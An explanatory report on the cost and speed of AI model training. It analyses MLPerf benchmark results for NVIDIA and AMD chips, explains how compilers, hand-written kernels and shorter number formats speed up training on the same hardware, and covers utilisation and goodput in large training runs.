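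AMD, NVIDIA's main rival in selling AI chips, had results on three of the seven tests. AMD (2026) reports that its MI355X came within 5% of NVIDIA's B200 at fine-tuning Llama 2 70B and within 6% at training Llama 3.1 8B. Those gaps are about as large as the noise, so the two chips are close to equal on these tests. NVIDIA's newer GB300 was well ahead of both. Eight GB300s fine-tuned Llama 2 70B in 5.6 minutes, compared with 8.3 minutes for eight MI355Xs.

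AMD also submitted its own first multi-server run, training FLUX.1 on 64 chips in 92 minutes. The cloud company Oracle, working with AMD, took 74 minutes with 512 of AMD's older MI300X chips. An entry with 32 of NVIDIA's newest chips took 66 minutes, so Oracle's system used 18 times as many chip-hours.

### What a record time costs in chip-hours

Entrants ran DeepSeek-V3 on clusters of several sizes, so speed can be separated from efficiency. The table converts the times that Wccftech lists.

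| Chips | GB200 minutes | GB200 chip-hours | GB300 minutes | GB300 chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 49.4 | 211 | 33.4 | 143 |
| 512 | 27.6 | 236 | 17.5 | 149 |
| 2,048 | 7.8 | 268 | 5.5 | 189 |
| 4,096 | 4.4 | 299 | 3.1 | 211 |
| 8,192 | 3.3 | 456 | 2.0 | 276 |

Training on 8,192 GB300s was only 16.5 times as fast as on 256, despite using 32 times as many chips. At the same hourly price per chip, the record run would cost 93% more than the 256-chip run. Quadrupling the chips from 2,048 to 8,192 made training only 2.7 times as fast, though CoreWeave calls this scaling "near-linear". Larger clusters lose efficiency because each chip does less arithmetic between exchanges of data, and they often need larger batches too.

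A bigger cluster can cancel the efficiency gain from a better chip. The 4,096 GB300s used as many chip-hours as the 256 GB200s, so a developer willing to wait longer could have used the older chips without needing more chip time. Most developers would accept a slower run to save money, within reason, but a company racing to release a model might not, and a large cluster lets it train faster.

Comparisons between companies are even easier to misread because the systems can differ in size. Wccftech reports a 13.1-fold difference on Llama 3.1 8B between NVIDIA's best time, 4.46 minutes, and that of its nearest competitor, AMD, at 58.63 minutes. But the NVIDIA system had 1,024 chips and the AMD system had 16. NVIDIA's record used 76 chip-hours, while AMD's entry used 16. With eight chips on each side, NVIDIA's GB300 was 1.37 times as fast as AMD's MI355X.

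### Splitting the gain between rounds

When a record falls, the improvement can come from more chips, better chips or better software. The first step is to take out the number of chips:

speed-up = (chips now ÷ chips before) × (chip-hours before ÷ chip-hours now)

The record training time for Llama 3.1 405B fell from 10 minutes on 5,120 chips in November 2025 to 7.07 minutes on 8,192 chips in June 2026. Training was 1.41 times as fast with 1.6 times as many chips, so the larger cluster accounts for the whole improvement. Chip-hours rose from 853 to 965, and a customer paying by the chip-hour would have paid 13% more.

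The opposite happened with FLUX.1. Between the same two rounds, the best time rose from 12.5 minutes to 17.1 because the largest entry shrank from 1,152 chips to 512, but chip-hours fell from 240 to 146. Some of that saving came from using a smaller cluster, and some from the newer GB300. A list of record times would show the slowdown but not the saving in chip-hours.

The second factor in the formula still combines the effects of chips, software and any efficiency lost by scaling up. Comparing results from two rounds that used the same type and number of chips isolates the effect of software. Isolating the effect of the chip requires results for equal numbers of two chip types in the same round, preferably with equally good software. The published data allow these comparisons only in some cases.

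CoreWeave trained Llama 3.1 405B in 9.77 minutes in June 2026, 2.8 times as fast as in its own entry a year earlier. The company attributes this to software and writes that the gain did not come from adding more GPUs. But its 2025 entry used 2,496 GB200s and its 2026 entry used 4,096 GB300s. The extra chips alone account for a factor of 1.64, which leaves 1.70 for everything else. CoreWeave also reports that its GB300s nearly matched GB200 systems with 25% more chips, which suggests a factor of about 1.25 for the better chip. That leaves roughly 1.36 for software and other changes:

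2.8 ≈ 1.64 (more chips) × 1.25 (better chips) × 1.36 (software and the rest)

The last two factors are rough, because different engineers tuned the systems.

Comparisons on the same chip suggest that software gains vary a lot between tests. On 512 Blackwell Ultra chips, the generation that includes the GB300, the training time for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 5.2 minutes in November 2025 to 4.64 in June 2026, a 1.12x speed-up that is not far above the noise. The fine-tuning record on 512 chips stayed at 0.40 minutes. AMD reports that the MI355X improved by 13% and 19% on its two language tests over about the same period, partly because AMD switched to a 4-bit format.

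Results on the DeepSeek-V3 test improved faster, as one might expect of a new test. NVIDIA (2026) reports that in version 6.1, released in November, 1,024 GB300s took 8.03 minutes. Nobody submitted a result for 1,024 chips in June, but the results for 512 and 2,048 chips imply a time of about 9.8 minutes. Software therefore seems to have made the same hardware about 1.2 times as fast in five months.

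Vendors often credit the chip with the whole improvement. NVIDIA reports a speed of 1,648 trillion operations per second for each GB300 on DeepSeek-V3, compared with 606 trillion in earlier GB200 results. It describes this 2.7-fold gain as roughly threefold in a single generation. In the June round, where both chips ran recent software, 256 GB300s were only 1.48 times as fast as 256 GB200s. If that ratio also holds outside the benchmark, better software accounts for the remaining factor of 1.8, and owners of the older chip could have gained much of that too.

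### Gains on paper and in the benchmark

According to NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest*, the GB300 was up to 1.6 times as fast as the GB200 at the same scale. By comparison, NVIDIA's specifications list a peak of 15,000 trillion operations per second for the GB300 and 10,000 trillion for the GB200 in its 4-bit format, and about 5,000 trillion for both chips in 8-bit formats. The table shows this comparison and two others.

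| Change of chip | Gain in 8-bit peak | Gain in 4-bit peak | Gain in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GH200 to H200 | 1.0 | no hardware support | 1.3–1.35 |
| GB200 to GB300 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.4–1.65 (DeepSeek-V3) |
| GB300 to Rubin | 3.5 | 2.3 | 1.4–2.0 |

The first row comes from KRAI, a British benchmarking company that tested the UK's national AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI. Its GH200s have the same generation of processor and the same peak throughput as NVIDIA's H200s, but took 30–35% longer to fine-tune Llama 2 70B than an equal number of H200s. KRAI observed that the GH200s drew about 510 watts during training, compared with 700 for the H200s. This largely explains the gap, because a chip with too little power or cooling runs below its specified speed.

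CoreWeave's GB300s trained DeepSeek-V3 at least 1.4 times as fast as GB200s, even though the run used an 8-bit format in which the GB300 has no advantage in peak throughput. NVIDIA attributes the gain partly to a higher power limit and partly to larger memory, which reduces both the data that chips exchange and the calculations they repeat.

Rubin's gain over the GB300 is smaller on the benchmark than in the chips' specifications. In the November round, 1,024 Rubin chips trained DeepSeek-V3 in 4.14 minutes, 1.9 times as fast as the same number of GB300s. Rubin was only 1.4 times as fast on the recommendation test and on a new test of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers. Extra arithmetic units don't speed up the parts of a training step that are limited by the speed of memory or of the links between chips. Rubin's results may improve, because this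 was its first round and NVIDIA has since shortened three of the times with newer software.

MLPerf doesn't collect prices, but Epoch AI's estimates imply that a GB300 costs about 13% more than a GB200. After adjusting for that difference, the speed-ups on DeepSeek-V3 amount to 25–46% more training per dollar of chip price, depending on the size of the cluster. The same calculation using the chips' specifications gives 32%, so price-performance based on specifications was a reasonable guide for this pair of chips. If a Rubin system costs more than 1.9 times as much per chip as a GB300 system, training DeepSeek-V3 on it will cost more in hardware, however good its specifications are.

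### Limits of the evidence

The June round had no results for Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, which had the best price-performance in Epoch AI's figures. Amazon didn't enter, and Google entered only NVIDIA chips. What The Chip Happened's *MLPerf Training v6.0*, an analysis for investors, counts 197 of the 227 results on NVIDIA hardware. Google (2026) published results for its Ironwood TPU in November, alongside others for NVIDIA chips. But companies choose which tests to enter and have little reason to publish poor results.

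Entrants also tune their software for the exact models in the suite. Anyone who starts from the vendor's code, as KRAI did, can easily reproduce the results. AMD's partners came within 6% of AMD's own times. A developer with a new model design has no such code and may need months to reach comparable speed.

The runs are very short. At the speed NVIDIA reports for the GB300, the 256-chip run on DeepSeek-V3 would have processed about 3 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained the original model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the test covers roughly 0.02% of that training. Chip failures and restarts from a saved copy slow down real training, but they rarely occur in a run of a few minutes.

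MLCommons replaces tests as models change, which keeps the suite relevant but makes long-term comparisons difficult. It replaced GPT-3 with Llama 3.1 405B in 2025 and had dropped the Llama test by November 2026, after three rounds. No language-model test has lasted long enough to show a ten-year trend, and results from different tests can't simply be joined into one series.

Small organisations can take part with few chips. Tiny corp, a small software company, entered a single server of AMD chips running its own compiler-based system, and KRAI used at most 64 of Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips. Only NVIDIA, CoreWeave and Microsoft's Azure ran tests on 2,048 chips or more in June. The record DeepSeek-V3 run took about two minutes on 8,192 GB300s and would have cost less than $3,000 even at $10 per chip-hour. But nobody rents out a cluster that large for so short a time, and few companies own one.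 Epoch AI's figures put the price of the chips at around $350 million, before servers and networking.

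## How compilers speed up training on the same chip, and by how much

Better software can make training cheaper without new chips. *TorchTitan* (2024), which describes a PyTorch-based training system, measured the effect for Llama 3.1 8B on H100s. Switching on PyTorch's compiler raised the number of tokens each chip processed per second by 7% on 8 chips and by 15% on 128. Also using 8-bit numbers for many of the matrix multiplications brought the total gain to 50% on 8 chips and 65% on 128. At a fixed hourly price, processing 65% more tokens per hour cuts the cost of a run by 39%.

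### The roofline model

A kernel loads numbers from memory, calculates with them and writes the results back. The chip can move data and calculate at the same time, so the slower of the two sets the pace. Engineers express this in the roofline model:

attainable speed = the smaller of peak throughput and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte moved)

For an H100 in BF16, the two limits are equal at 295 operations per byte, so steps that do fewer operations per byte leave some of the chip idle. A graph of attainable speed against operations per byte slopes upwards to that point and then runs flat.

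Adding two matrices takes one operation for every three numbers moved, two in and one out. At two bytes per number, that is one operation per 6 bytes. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes 2n³ operations and moves at least 6n² bytes, or at most n/3 operations per byte.

| Step on an H100, in BF16 | Operations per byte | Attainable speed (trillion per second) | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two matrices | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.06% |
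| Multiplying two 512 × 512 matrices | 171 | 572 | 58% |
| Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices | 1,365 | 989 | 100% |

Large matrix multiplications make up nearly all of a language model's operations but a smaller share of its training time. The model also adds, scales and normalises numbers between multiplications, and those steps run at a tiny fraction of the chip's peak speed. Engineers can speed them up only by moving less data, and compilers automate much of that work.

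### From a model to kernels

PyTorch normally runs in "eager" mode, carrying out each operation as soon as the program reaches it. *PyTorch 2* (Ansel, Yang et al., 2024) explains that researchers prefer this mode because it is easy to understand and debug. But a framework that handles one operation at a time can't combine it with the next. To combine operations, a compiler first has to collect them into a graph.

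PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, intercepts the program just before it runs and extracts the sequence of operations into a graph. When the program does something that doesn't fit in a graph, such as choosing between two branches based on a computed number, the compiler ends the graph. Python runs that part normally, and a new graph starts after it. Of 80 models that Ansel and colleagues took from open-source projects, 74 worked with this method and 52 needed only one graph. JAX, a framework built around the XLA compiler, has a simpler capture method but requires code written to suit it.

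A captured graph is valid only under certain conditions, such as a particular input size. According to *Trident* (2026), the compiler records these conditions as "guards" and checks them before reusing the graph. If no stored version fits, it compiles a new one. When Wen and colleagues gave one compiled computation four new input sizes, recompiling took 2.5 seconds in total. A version that accepts varying input sizes took 0.8 seconds to compile but ran 3–11% slower. Language-model training mostly repeats the same input size, so developers can use the faster, specialised version.

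The compiler then prepares the graph for the hardware. According to OpenXLA's *XLA:GPU Architecture Overview*, XLA splits the work across chips according to the programmer's annotations and adds the data exchanges this requires. XLA also chooses whether to store each matrix row by row or column by column. If the program swaps a matrix's rows and columns, XLA can often change the order in which later steps read the numbers instead of moving them.

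**Fusion** comes next, and OpenXLA calls it XLA's most important optimisation. Its example multiplies two lists of numbers, y and z, adds a third list, x, and sums the result. Without fusion, the chip runs three kernels, and each one stores its result in memory for the next. A fused kernel keeps the intermediate results in registers, the small stores next to the arithmetic units. If each list has N numbers, the traffic is:

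| Kernel | Numbers read | Numbers written |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply y by z | 2N | N |
| Add x | 2N | N |
| Sum | N | 1 |
| All three, separately | 5N | 2N + 1 |
| One fused kernel | 3N | 1 |

With a billion BF16 numbers in each list, fusion reduces the traffic from 14 GB to 6 GB. On an H100, this cuts the time from about 4.2 milliseconds to 1.8, making the calculation 2.3 times as fast. The arithmetic would take only about 0.05 milliseconds even on the H100's ordinary circuits, which are much slower than its tensor cores.

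Fusing a longer chain of operations saves more data movement. Ten consecutive operations that each read and write a list of N numbers move 20N numbers when run separately but only 2N when fused. Wen and colleagues measured their 8.21-fold speedup on such a chain, and the temporary memory it needed fell from 192 MB to 32 MB.

Compilers can't fuse some operations. If one kernel writes a list forwards and the next reads it backwards, the second needs numbers that the first hasn't produced yet. PyTorch's compiler lists the allowed fusions, ranks them partly by how much memory traffic they would save, applies them in order, and repeats this until none are left.

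**Tiling** divides a large operation into blocks that fit in the chip's fast internal memory. Multiplying a 1,024 × 512 matrix by a 512 × 2,048 one takes 1.07 billion multiplications, which would require 2.1 billion loads if the kernel fetched both numbers each time. With 64 × 64 tiles, the kernel uses each number it loads 64 times and needs only 34 million loads. Larger tiles allow more reuse but take up more internal memory, so the best size depends on both the chip and the matrices.

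The compiler also has to **choose a kernel** for each operation. For matrix multiplications, it can call an already tuned kernel from NVIDIA's libraries or generate its own, often using a language called Triton. Library kernels are reliably fast, but the compiler often can't fuse other operations into them. In one of OpenXLA's examples, the program multiplies two matrices, scales the result by 0.125 and flips its sign. XLA generates a single Triton kernel with 64 × 64 tiles that does all three steps, so the product doesn't go to memory before it is scaled and its sign is flipped. PyTorch's compiler has a similar choice, as *PyGraph* (2025) describes, and in its most thorough mode it times the candidates on the actual chip.

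Finally, the compiler **schedules** the kernels. It sets their order and reuses memory once no later kernel uses the contents. OpenXLA's *From HLO to Thunks* also lists steps that let chips exchange data in the background while other kernels run.

Ansel and colleagues measured how much each optimisation contributes by switching off one at a time. They trained language models from the Hugging Face library using 16-bit numbers on an A100, NVIDIA's chip before the H100.

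| PyTorch compiler setting | Training speed relative to eager mode |
|---|---|
| All optimisations | 1.45 |
| No Triton kernels for matrix multiplication | 1.41 |
| No CUDA graphs (explained below) | 1.37 |
| No reordering of loops and memory layouts | 1.28 |
| No fusion of any kind | 0.59 |

Without fusion, the compiled models were much slower than the uncompiled ones. The compiler breaks complex operations into simple ones, then relies on fusion to recombine them.

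### Kernels that engineers write by hand

Compilers rearrange calculations but seldom find a different algorithm, so people still write the most demanding kernels by hand. The best-known is FlashAttention, which performs the calculations in a model's attention layers. These layers score every token against the others, turn the scores into weights and use them to combine information from the tokens. For a text of 32,768 tokens, the table of scores has over a billion entries and takes up 2.1 GB in BF16, and each layer computes many such tables. A straightforward program writes each table to memory and reads it back.

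FlashAttention works through the table in tiles and never stores all of it. Each weight depends on all the scores in its row, so the kernel keeps a running maximum and a running total, and corrects its earlier results whenever a later tile changes the maximum or total. This is a form of fusion, but it required mathematical insight.

Good hand-written kernels leave a compiler little to improve. When Wen and colleagues compiled an attention block, it ran no faster, because PyTorch was already using an optimised kernel. A block made up mostly of matrix multiplications sped up by 1%.

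Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues (2025) describe similar work at AMD in *Technical Dive into AMD MLPerf Training v5.1 Submission*. Matrix multiplication took up most of the kernel time in their two tests, followed by attention. They searched for the best tile sizes, wrote a faster attention kernel and fused several smaller operations. Outside the kernels, they cut the time needed to check a model on held-out text from 15 minutes to 3 by using fewer processes to load the data.

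### Keeping the chip supplied with work

A GPU depends on a CPU to launch its kernels. Suppose a training step consists of 10,000 kernels that take 3 microseconds each, but the CPU needs 5 microseconds to launch each one. The step takes 50 milliseconds, although the GPU is busy for only 30. A CUDA graph removes most of this delay by recording the launches once and replaying them all with a single command.

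Replaying a CUDA graph reuses the recorded sizes and memory locations, which is a problem for mixture-of-experts models because the number of tokens each expert sub-network receives changes at every step. The CPU used to wait for the GPU to send it these counts before launching the next kernels. For the June 2026 MLPerf round, NVIDIA rewrote the kernels to read the sizes directly from GPU memory, so one graph could cover an entire training step. This also helps on large clusters, where a short delay on one machine can hold up thousands of chips.

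Chips also lose time waiting for each other. When several chips share a matrix multiplication, they can split it into chunks and exchange the results of one chunk while calculating the next. This raised training speed by 13% in *TorchTitan*'s test with Llama 3.1 70B on 256 H100s.

For very large models, developers arrange groups of chips in a pipeline, with each group holding some of the model's layers. Later groups wait at the start of each step, and earlier groups wait at some points before it ends. With 16 groups and a batch cut into 32 pieces, each group works for 32 turns and waits for 15, so it is idle 32% of the time. If each group instead holds two smaller sets of layers from different parts of the model, the wait falls to 7.5 turns, or 19% of the time. *TorchTitan* reports that an interleaved schedule of this kind was 30% faster than the simpler one in a test with Llama 3.1 405B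 on 512 H100s.

### Shorter number formats

The main difficulty with shorter formats is their limited range. An 8-bit or 4-bit format can represent only a few values, so software multiplies each group of numbers by a scale factor to fit them within the format's range. Basic FP8 training uses one scale factor for a whole matrix. MXFP8 uses one for every 32 numbers, and NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit format, uses one for every 16.

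The magnitude of a 4-bit number in NVFP4 can be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6. If the largest number in a group is 12, the scale is 2, and a value of 4.5 becomes 4. But if the group contains an outlier of 120, the scale is 20 and the smallest nonzero value is 10, so 4.5 becomes 0. Small groups limit this loss of precision because an outlier affects only the numbers in its own group.

Current training methods add further protection by applying a mathematical rotation that spreads an outlier across its group. They also round some values randomly, so that 4.5 becomes 4 three quarters of the time and 6 otherwise. This keeps the average correct, and errors tend to cancel out over many steps. The methods also keep certain layers in BF16.

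Scaling and converting numbers takes time too. *TorchAO* (2025) timed a small block of operations on an H100, including the backward pass, in FP8 and BF16. With all three matrix dimensions at 1,024, FP8 ran at only 0.77 times the speed of BF16. At 4,096 it was 1.26 times as fast. The best result, with two dimensions of 16,384, was 1.47 times, well short of the twofold difference in peak throughput. The conversion work grows with the number of entries, while the saving grows with the number of multiplications, so FP8 is faster only for large matrices.

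### Checking the quality of the model

A faster, shorter format is useful only if the model learns as well as it would in a longer one. Researchers check this by training the same model twice on the same data, once in each format. They then compare the two versions' loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, and their scores on tasks such as mathematics and coding.

*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) compares a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4 with the same model trained in FP8. The NVFP4 model's loss was slightly higher throughout, but its task scores were about the same. Switching to BF16 near the end of training reduced the gap in loss.

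Smaller studies have measured how much NVFP4 raises loss relative to BF16. In *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026), a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 60 billion tokens reached a loss of 2.169 in BF16 and 2.181 in NVFP4, a gap of 0.59% that widened to 0.94% without the study's new correction method. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues trained two larger models on a trillion tokens each. Their best method left a gap of just under 1.2% for an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.81% for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model.

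Agrusa and colleagues also found that short tests can mislead. When they used NVFP4 in every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, training broke down after about 300 billion tokens. Keeping the last 15% of the network in BF16 prevented the failure. The ranking of methods didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker methods often looked better at first. An MLPerf run on DeepSeek-V3 processes only about 3 billion tokens, so meeting its quality target is little evidence that a 4-bit method will survive a full training run.

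The BF16 layers also limit the speedup. Rubin's peak 4-bit speed is 8.75 times its peak BF16 speed. If 15% of the matrix arithmetic stays in BF16 and everything runs at peak speed, the arithmetic finishes only 4.0 times as fast as it would entirely in BF16.

A small gap in loss can also cost money if the developer has to train longer to close it. Suppose a shorter number format makes each step 40% faster, but the model needs 15% more tokens to reach the same loss. The training cost then falls by 18%, instead of the 29% it would fall without the extra tokens.

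In November 2025, Arunachalam and colleagues wrote that 4-bit training was not ready for use, because many runs had to return to FP8 partway through to reach the required accuracy. AMD used a 4-bit format in MLPerf seven months later, but those benchmark runs were too short to settle whether the format is safe for much longer training.

### Measured gains on the same chip

The average speedup from torch.compile is much larger than the speedup for a big language model. Ansel and colleagues measured an average training speedup of 1.41x across more than 180 models on an A100. *TorchBench* (2023) found an average of 1.30x. In *Environmental Impact of Hardware Usage and Replacement Practices in Local AI Training*, López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card. They measured images processed per joule of electricity and report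 that speed followed a similar trend.

| Source | What the chips trained | Gain from torch.compile |
|---|---|---|
| Ansel and colleagues | Over 180 models, average | 41% |
| *TorchBench* | A varied set of models, average | 30% |
| *TorchTitan* | Llama 3.1 8B on 128 chips | 15% |
| *TorchTitan* | Llama 3.1 8B on 8 chips | 7% |
| López-Rauhut and colleagues | Vision transformer | about 8% (per joule) |

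The roofline model may explain this. Many of the models in the two averages are small and have many short, memory-limited steps that a compiler can fuse. Llama and the vision transformer spend more of their time on large matrix multiplications, which already use fast kernels. Ansel and colleagues left the optimiser out of their timings, so their figure doesn't cover a complete training step.

Compiling can raise or lower memory use. *TorchBench* found that compiled training needed 31% more GPU memory on average, while in *TorchTitan*'s Llama tests it needed 6–7% less. Extra memory use can force a developer to process smaller batches, which may cancel part of the speedup.

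Ansel and colleagues also gave the same captured graphs to XLA. For 16-bit training, XLA made a collection of vision models 1.27 times as fast as eager mode, compared with 1.50 times for PyTorch's own compiler. It slowed the Hugging Face models to about a quarter of their eager speed, and only 18 of the 45 worked. But Ansel and colleagues had built PyTorch's compiler, and XLA's developers designed it for other frameworks, so the results are poor evidence of how XLA performs with JAX.

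NVIDIA reports that three months of software work raised the training speed of DeepSeek-V3, one of the largest models, from 1,298 to 1,648 trillion operations per second per GB300. This 27% gain on the same chip lowers the cost of a given run by 21%.

| Change | Gain on DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|
| CUDA graphs for the whole step, with more fusion | over 8% |
| Faster routing of tokens to experts | 5% |
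| More exchanges between chips during arithmetic | 8% |
| More even division of work along the pipeline | 4% |
| Attention in MXFP8 | not stated |

The four stated gains multiply to 1.27, which accounts for the entire improvement and leaves none to attribute to the change to attention. The individual figures are therefore approximate at best. They also come from the vendor, which had a strong incentive to tune for this benchmark.

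CUDA graphs and fusion brought a much larger gain of 93% on GPT-OSS 20B. That model uses a tenth as many parameters per token as DeepSeek-V3, so its kernels probably finish faster, and launching them had probably taken up a larger share of the training time. Software gains on one model are therefore a poor guide to gains on another.

Data on energy use come from a wider range of companies. *MLPerf Power* (Tschand, Rajan and colleagues, 2024) compared entries from consecutive benchmark rounds that used identical hardware. Energy efficiency improved in 89% of cases, and by more than half in 18% of cases. These tests measured inference, the use of finished models, on data-centre machines. Better energy efficiency also doesn't always mean higher speed. On one smaller device, software changes improved energy efficiency by 28% but slightly reduced performance. The results show that software often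 keeps improving after a chip goes on sale, but they can't be used to estimate savings in training.

The number format often matters more than the compiler. In López-Rauhut and colleagues' tests, mixing 16-bit and 32-bit numbers instead of using 32-bit numbers throughout made training 2.9 times as energy-efficient. Adding compilation and FlashAttention raised that to about 4 times. These measurements cover how fast the chip processed images, and the researchers note that changing the format could also affect how many images the model needs.

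Default settings can matter just as much. Early versions of PyTorch used a faster, less precise format for 32-bit multiplication. Version 1.12 turned this format off by default to favour accuracy, which cut the default configuration's energy efficiency by nearly half. A developer who upgraded without changing the setting would have paid much more for the same training.

### From one kernel to a whole run

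Reports of faster kernels can sound more important than they are, because each kernel takes only part of the training time. Amdahl's law gives the effect on the whole run. If a kernel takes a fraction f of the time and becomes s times as fast, then

new time ÷ old time = (1 − f) + f ÷ s

If a kernel takes 10% of training time, making it twice as fast cuts the total by 5%. No speedup of that kernel could save more than 10%.

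In its work on DeepSeek-V3, NVIDIA made the kernels that route tokens to experts 5 times as fast. Even with other changes to routing and communication, the whole training run became only 5% faster. By Amdahl's law, the routing kernels can't have taken more than about 6% of the original training time.

*Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) improves an attention kernel that specialists had already tuned for NVIDIA's B200, making it 7.3% faster on average. If attention takes 10% of a run, that saves 0.7% of the time. The average also includes attention in which every token can use information from every other, but most language models use causal attention, in which a token can use only earlier ones. For causal attention, the new kernel was 8% faster in the backward pass but 1.5% slower in the forward pass.

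AI systems now write kernels as well. A language model proposes code, and a test program compiles it, compares its output with a reference version and measures its speed. The model can then use the results to try again. *KernelBench* (2025) provides a standard set of kernel-writing tasks, ranging from single operations to complete models. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to write Triton kernels.

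The speedups in this research depend heavily on the baseline. Many studies compare an AI-written kernel with PyTorch's eager mode, although a developer could get part of the same gain by switching on PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile. In *Dr. Kernel*'s tests, AI models generally beat torch.compile less often than they beat eager mode. Small changes that gave a slight advantage over eager mode usually gave none over compiled code. However, *KernelBench* found that torch.compile could be slower than eager mode on small single operations because of its own overhead.

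If an AI-written kernel is 1.5 times as fast as eager mode and the compiled version is 1.3 times as fast, the AI-written kernel is 1.15 times as fast as the compiled one. If the compiled version takes up 10% of a compiled training run's time, replacing it shortens the run by only 1.3%. That would save $1.3 million on a $100 million run, which could easily pay for the work, but only $1,300 on a $100,000 run.

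Testing is the main bottleneck for AI-written kernels. *GenAI for Systems* (Tschand, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 275 papers, finds that AI models generate candidates much faster than computers can compile, check and time them. It also warns that the correctness of these kernels is fragile and that measured speed can mislead, so newer tests run each kernel in several configurations. A subtle error matters more in training than in a benchmark because it could spoil weeks of work before anyone notices. Still, generating many kernels quickly could help most where experts have had no time to tune the code, such as for unusual model designs and new chips.

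### Why the gains level off and new chips bring them back

In practice, utilisation on an H100 usually reaches at most 80–85% of peak. In *TorchTitan*'s runs with Llama 3.1 8B, utilisation was 33–42% before the switch to 8-bit numbers. Removing all other delays could therefore make those runs at most about 1.9 to 2.6 times as fast, without a change of number format or model.

That range is close to NVIDIA's experience. VentureBeat reported in June 2024 that David Salvator, a director at NVIDIA, put the usual gain from software over a chip generation's lifetime at 2 to 2.5 times. López-Rauhut and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ran PyTorch versions from late 2020 to mid-2026 on the same card. With all available optimisations switched on, energy efficiency roughly doubled by early 2024 and then hardly changed. The rise wasn't steady, as version 2.0 was 25% less efficient than the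 version it replaced.

A new chip restarts this process because designers don't improve all its parts equally. According to *Attn-QAT* (2026), the B200 multiplies matrices about twice as fast as the H100 but is no faster at calculating exponentials, which attention also needs. Suppose an attention kernel on an H100 runs both operations at the same time, with the multiplications taking 10 microseconds and the exponentials taking 8. On a B200, the multiplications take 5 microseconds but the exponentials still take 8, so the kernel is only 1.25 times as fast.

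Engineers responded with a new version, FlashAttention-4. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that it replaces some exponentials with polynomial approximations, which other circuits can calculate. It also skips some corrections that earlier versions made after each tile. These changes would have been much less useful on the H100, where exponentials were less of a bottleneck.

NVIDIA then doubled the rate at which the B300, its Blackwell Ultra chip, computes exponentials, and raised its peak 4-bit speed by half. Each of the chip's processing units kept the same amount of memory reserved for intermediate results. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) found that attention as a whole did not become 1.5 times as fast. In one test with 32,768 tokens, the B300 was slightly slower than a GB200, at 2,945 trillion operations per second versus 2,998 trillion.

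A kernel tuned for one chip can also run inefficiently on a slightly different one. The GB200 in that study had 152 processing units available, while the B300 had 148. If a kernel divides its work into 152 equal parts, the B300 has to run the last four in a second round while its other 144 units sit idle. Once someone notices the problem, recompiling the kernel for the new chip fixes it.

Rubin's FP8 peak is 8.8 times the H100's, but its memory bandwidth is only 5.7 times as high. A run on the H100 might spend 70% of its time on 8-bit matrix multiplication and 30% on memory-limited steps. If each part speeds up in line with the hardware, the run becomes 7.6 times as fast on Rubin, and the memory-limited steps grow to 40% of its time. Utilisation that was 40% on the H100 would fall to 34%, and fusing the memory-limited steps would save a larger share of the run time than it did on the H100.

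## What developers report from large training runs

When Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model in 2024, its H100 GPUs did useful arithmetic at 38–43% of their peak speed, and the run stopped about once every three hours. Developers publish figures like these in technical reports on their open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The reports cover weeks of work on thousands of chips, including failures and delays that benchmarks miss.

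### From tokens per second to utilisation

Utilisation follows from the training speed and the number of operations per token. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for China. According to Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, the cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day, and each token took about 250 billion operations. Hence

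272.8 billion tokens ÷ 86,400 seconds ÷ 2,048 chips = 1,542 tokens per second per chip

1,542 × 250 billion operations = 385 trillion FLOP/s

385 trillion ÷ 989 trillion (BF16 peak) = 39%

The usual rule of 6 operations per parameter gives only 222 billion operations per token for the model's 37 billion active parameters. Most of the remaining operations are comparisons between tokens in the attention layers. Some developers also count the half of those comparisons that a good attention kernel skips, which would raise the calculated utilisation to 44%. DeepSeek did most of its matrix arithmetic in FP8, and measured against the FP8 peak, utilisation for the same run was just under 20%.

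### Goodput

Thousands of chips train a model in step, so one failure can stop them all. Engineers then restart from the last saved copy of the model, and the chips repeat any work they did after that save. Goodput is the share of elapsed time that goes into progress the developer keeps. Suppose a cluster saves a copy every 30 minutes, fails every three hours and takes 10 minutes to restart. Each failure wastes an average of 25 minutes, 15 on lost work and 10 on the restart, so goodput is 155 ÷ 180, or 86%.

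Utilisation usually covers only the time when the chips are training, so the two measures multiply. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) gives the hardware capacity that a run takes up as

capacity used = model operations ÷ (utilisation × goodput)

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training at Meta. Meta had planned 47 of them, mostly for maintenance. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78% of the other 419. Meta still spent over 90% of the time on useful training, so the average interruption took up no more than about 17 minutes of training time. Software handled nearly all the interruptions, and only three required substantial work by engineers.

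Earlier runs did much worse. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports that failures took up 56% of the total time when Meta trained its OPT-175B model on 992 A100s. By contrast, *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites 97% productive training time for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, over three months on 9,600 GPUs.

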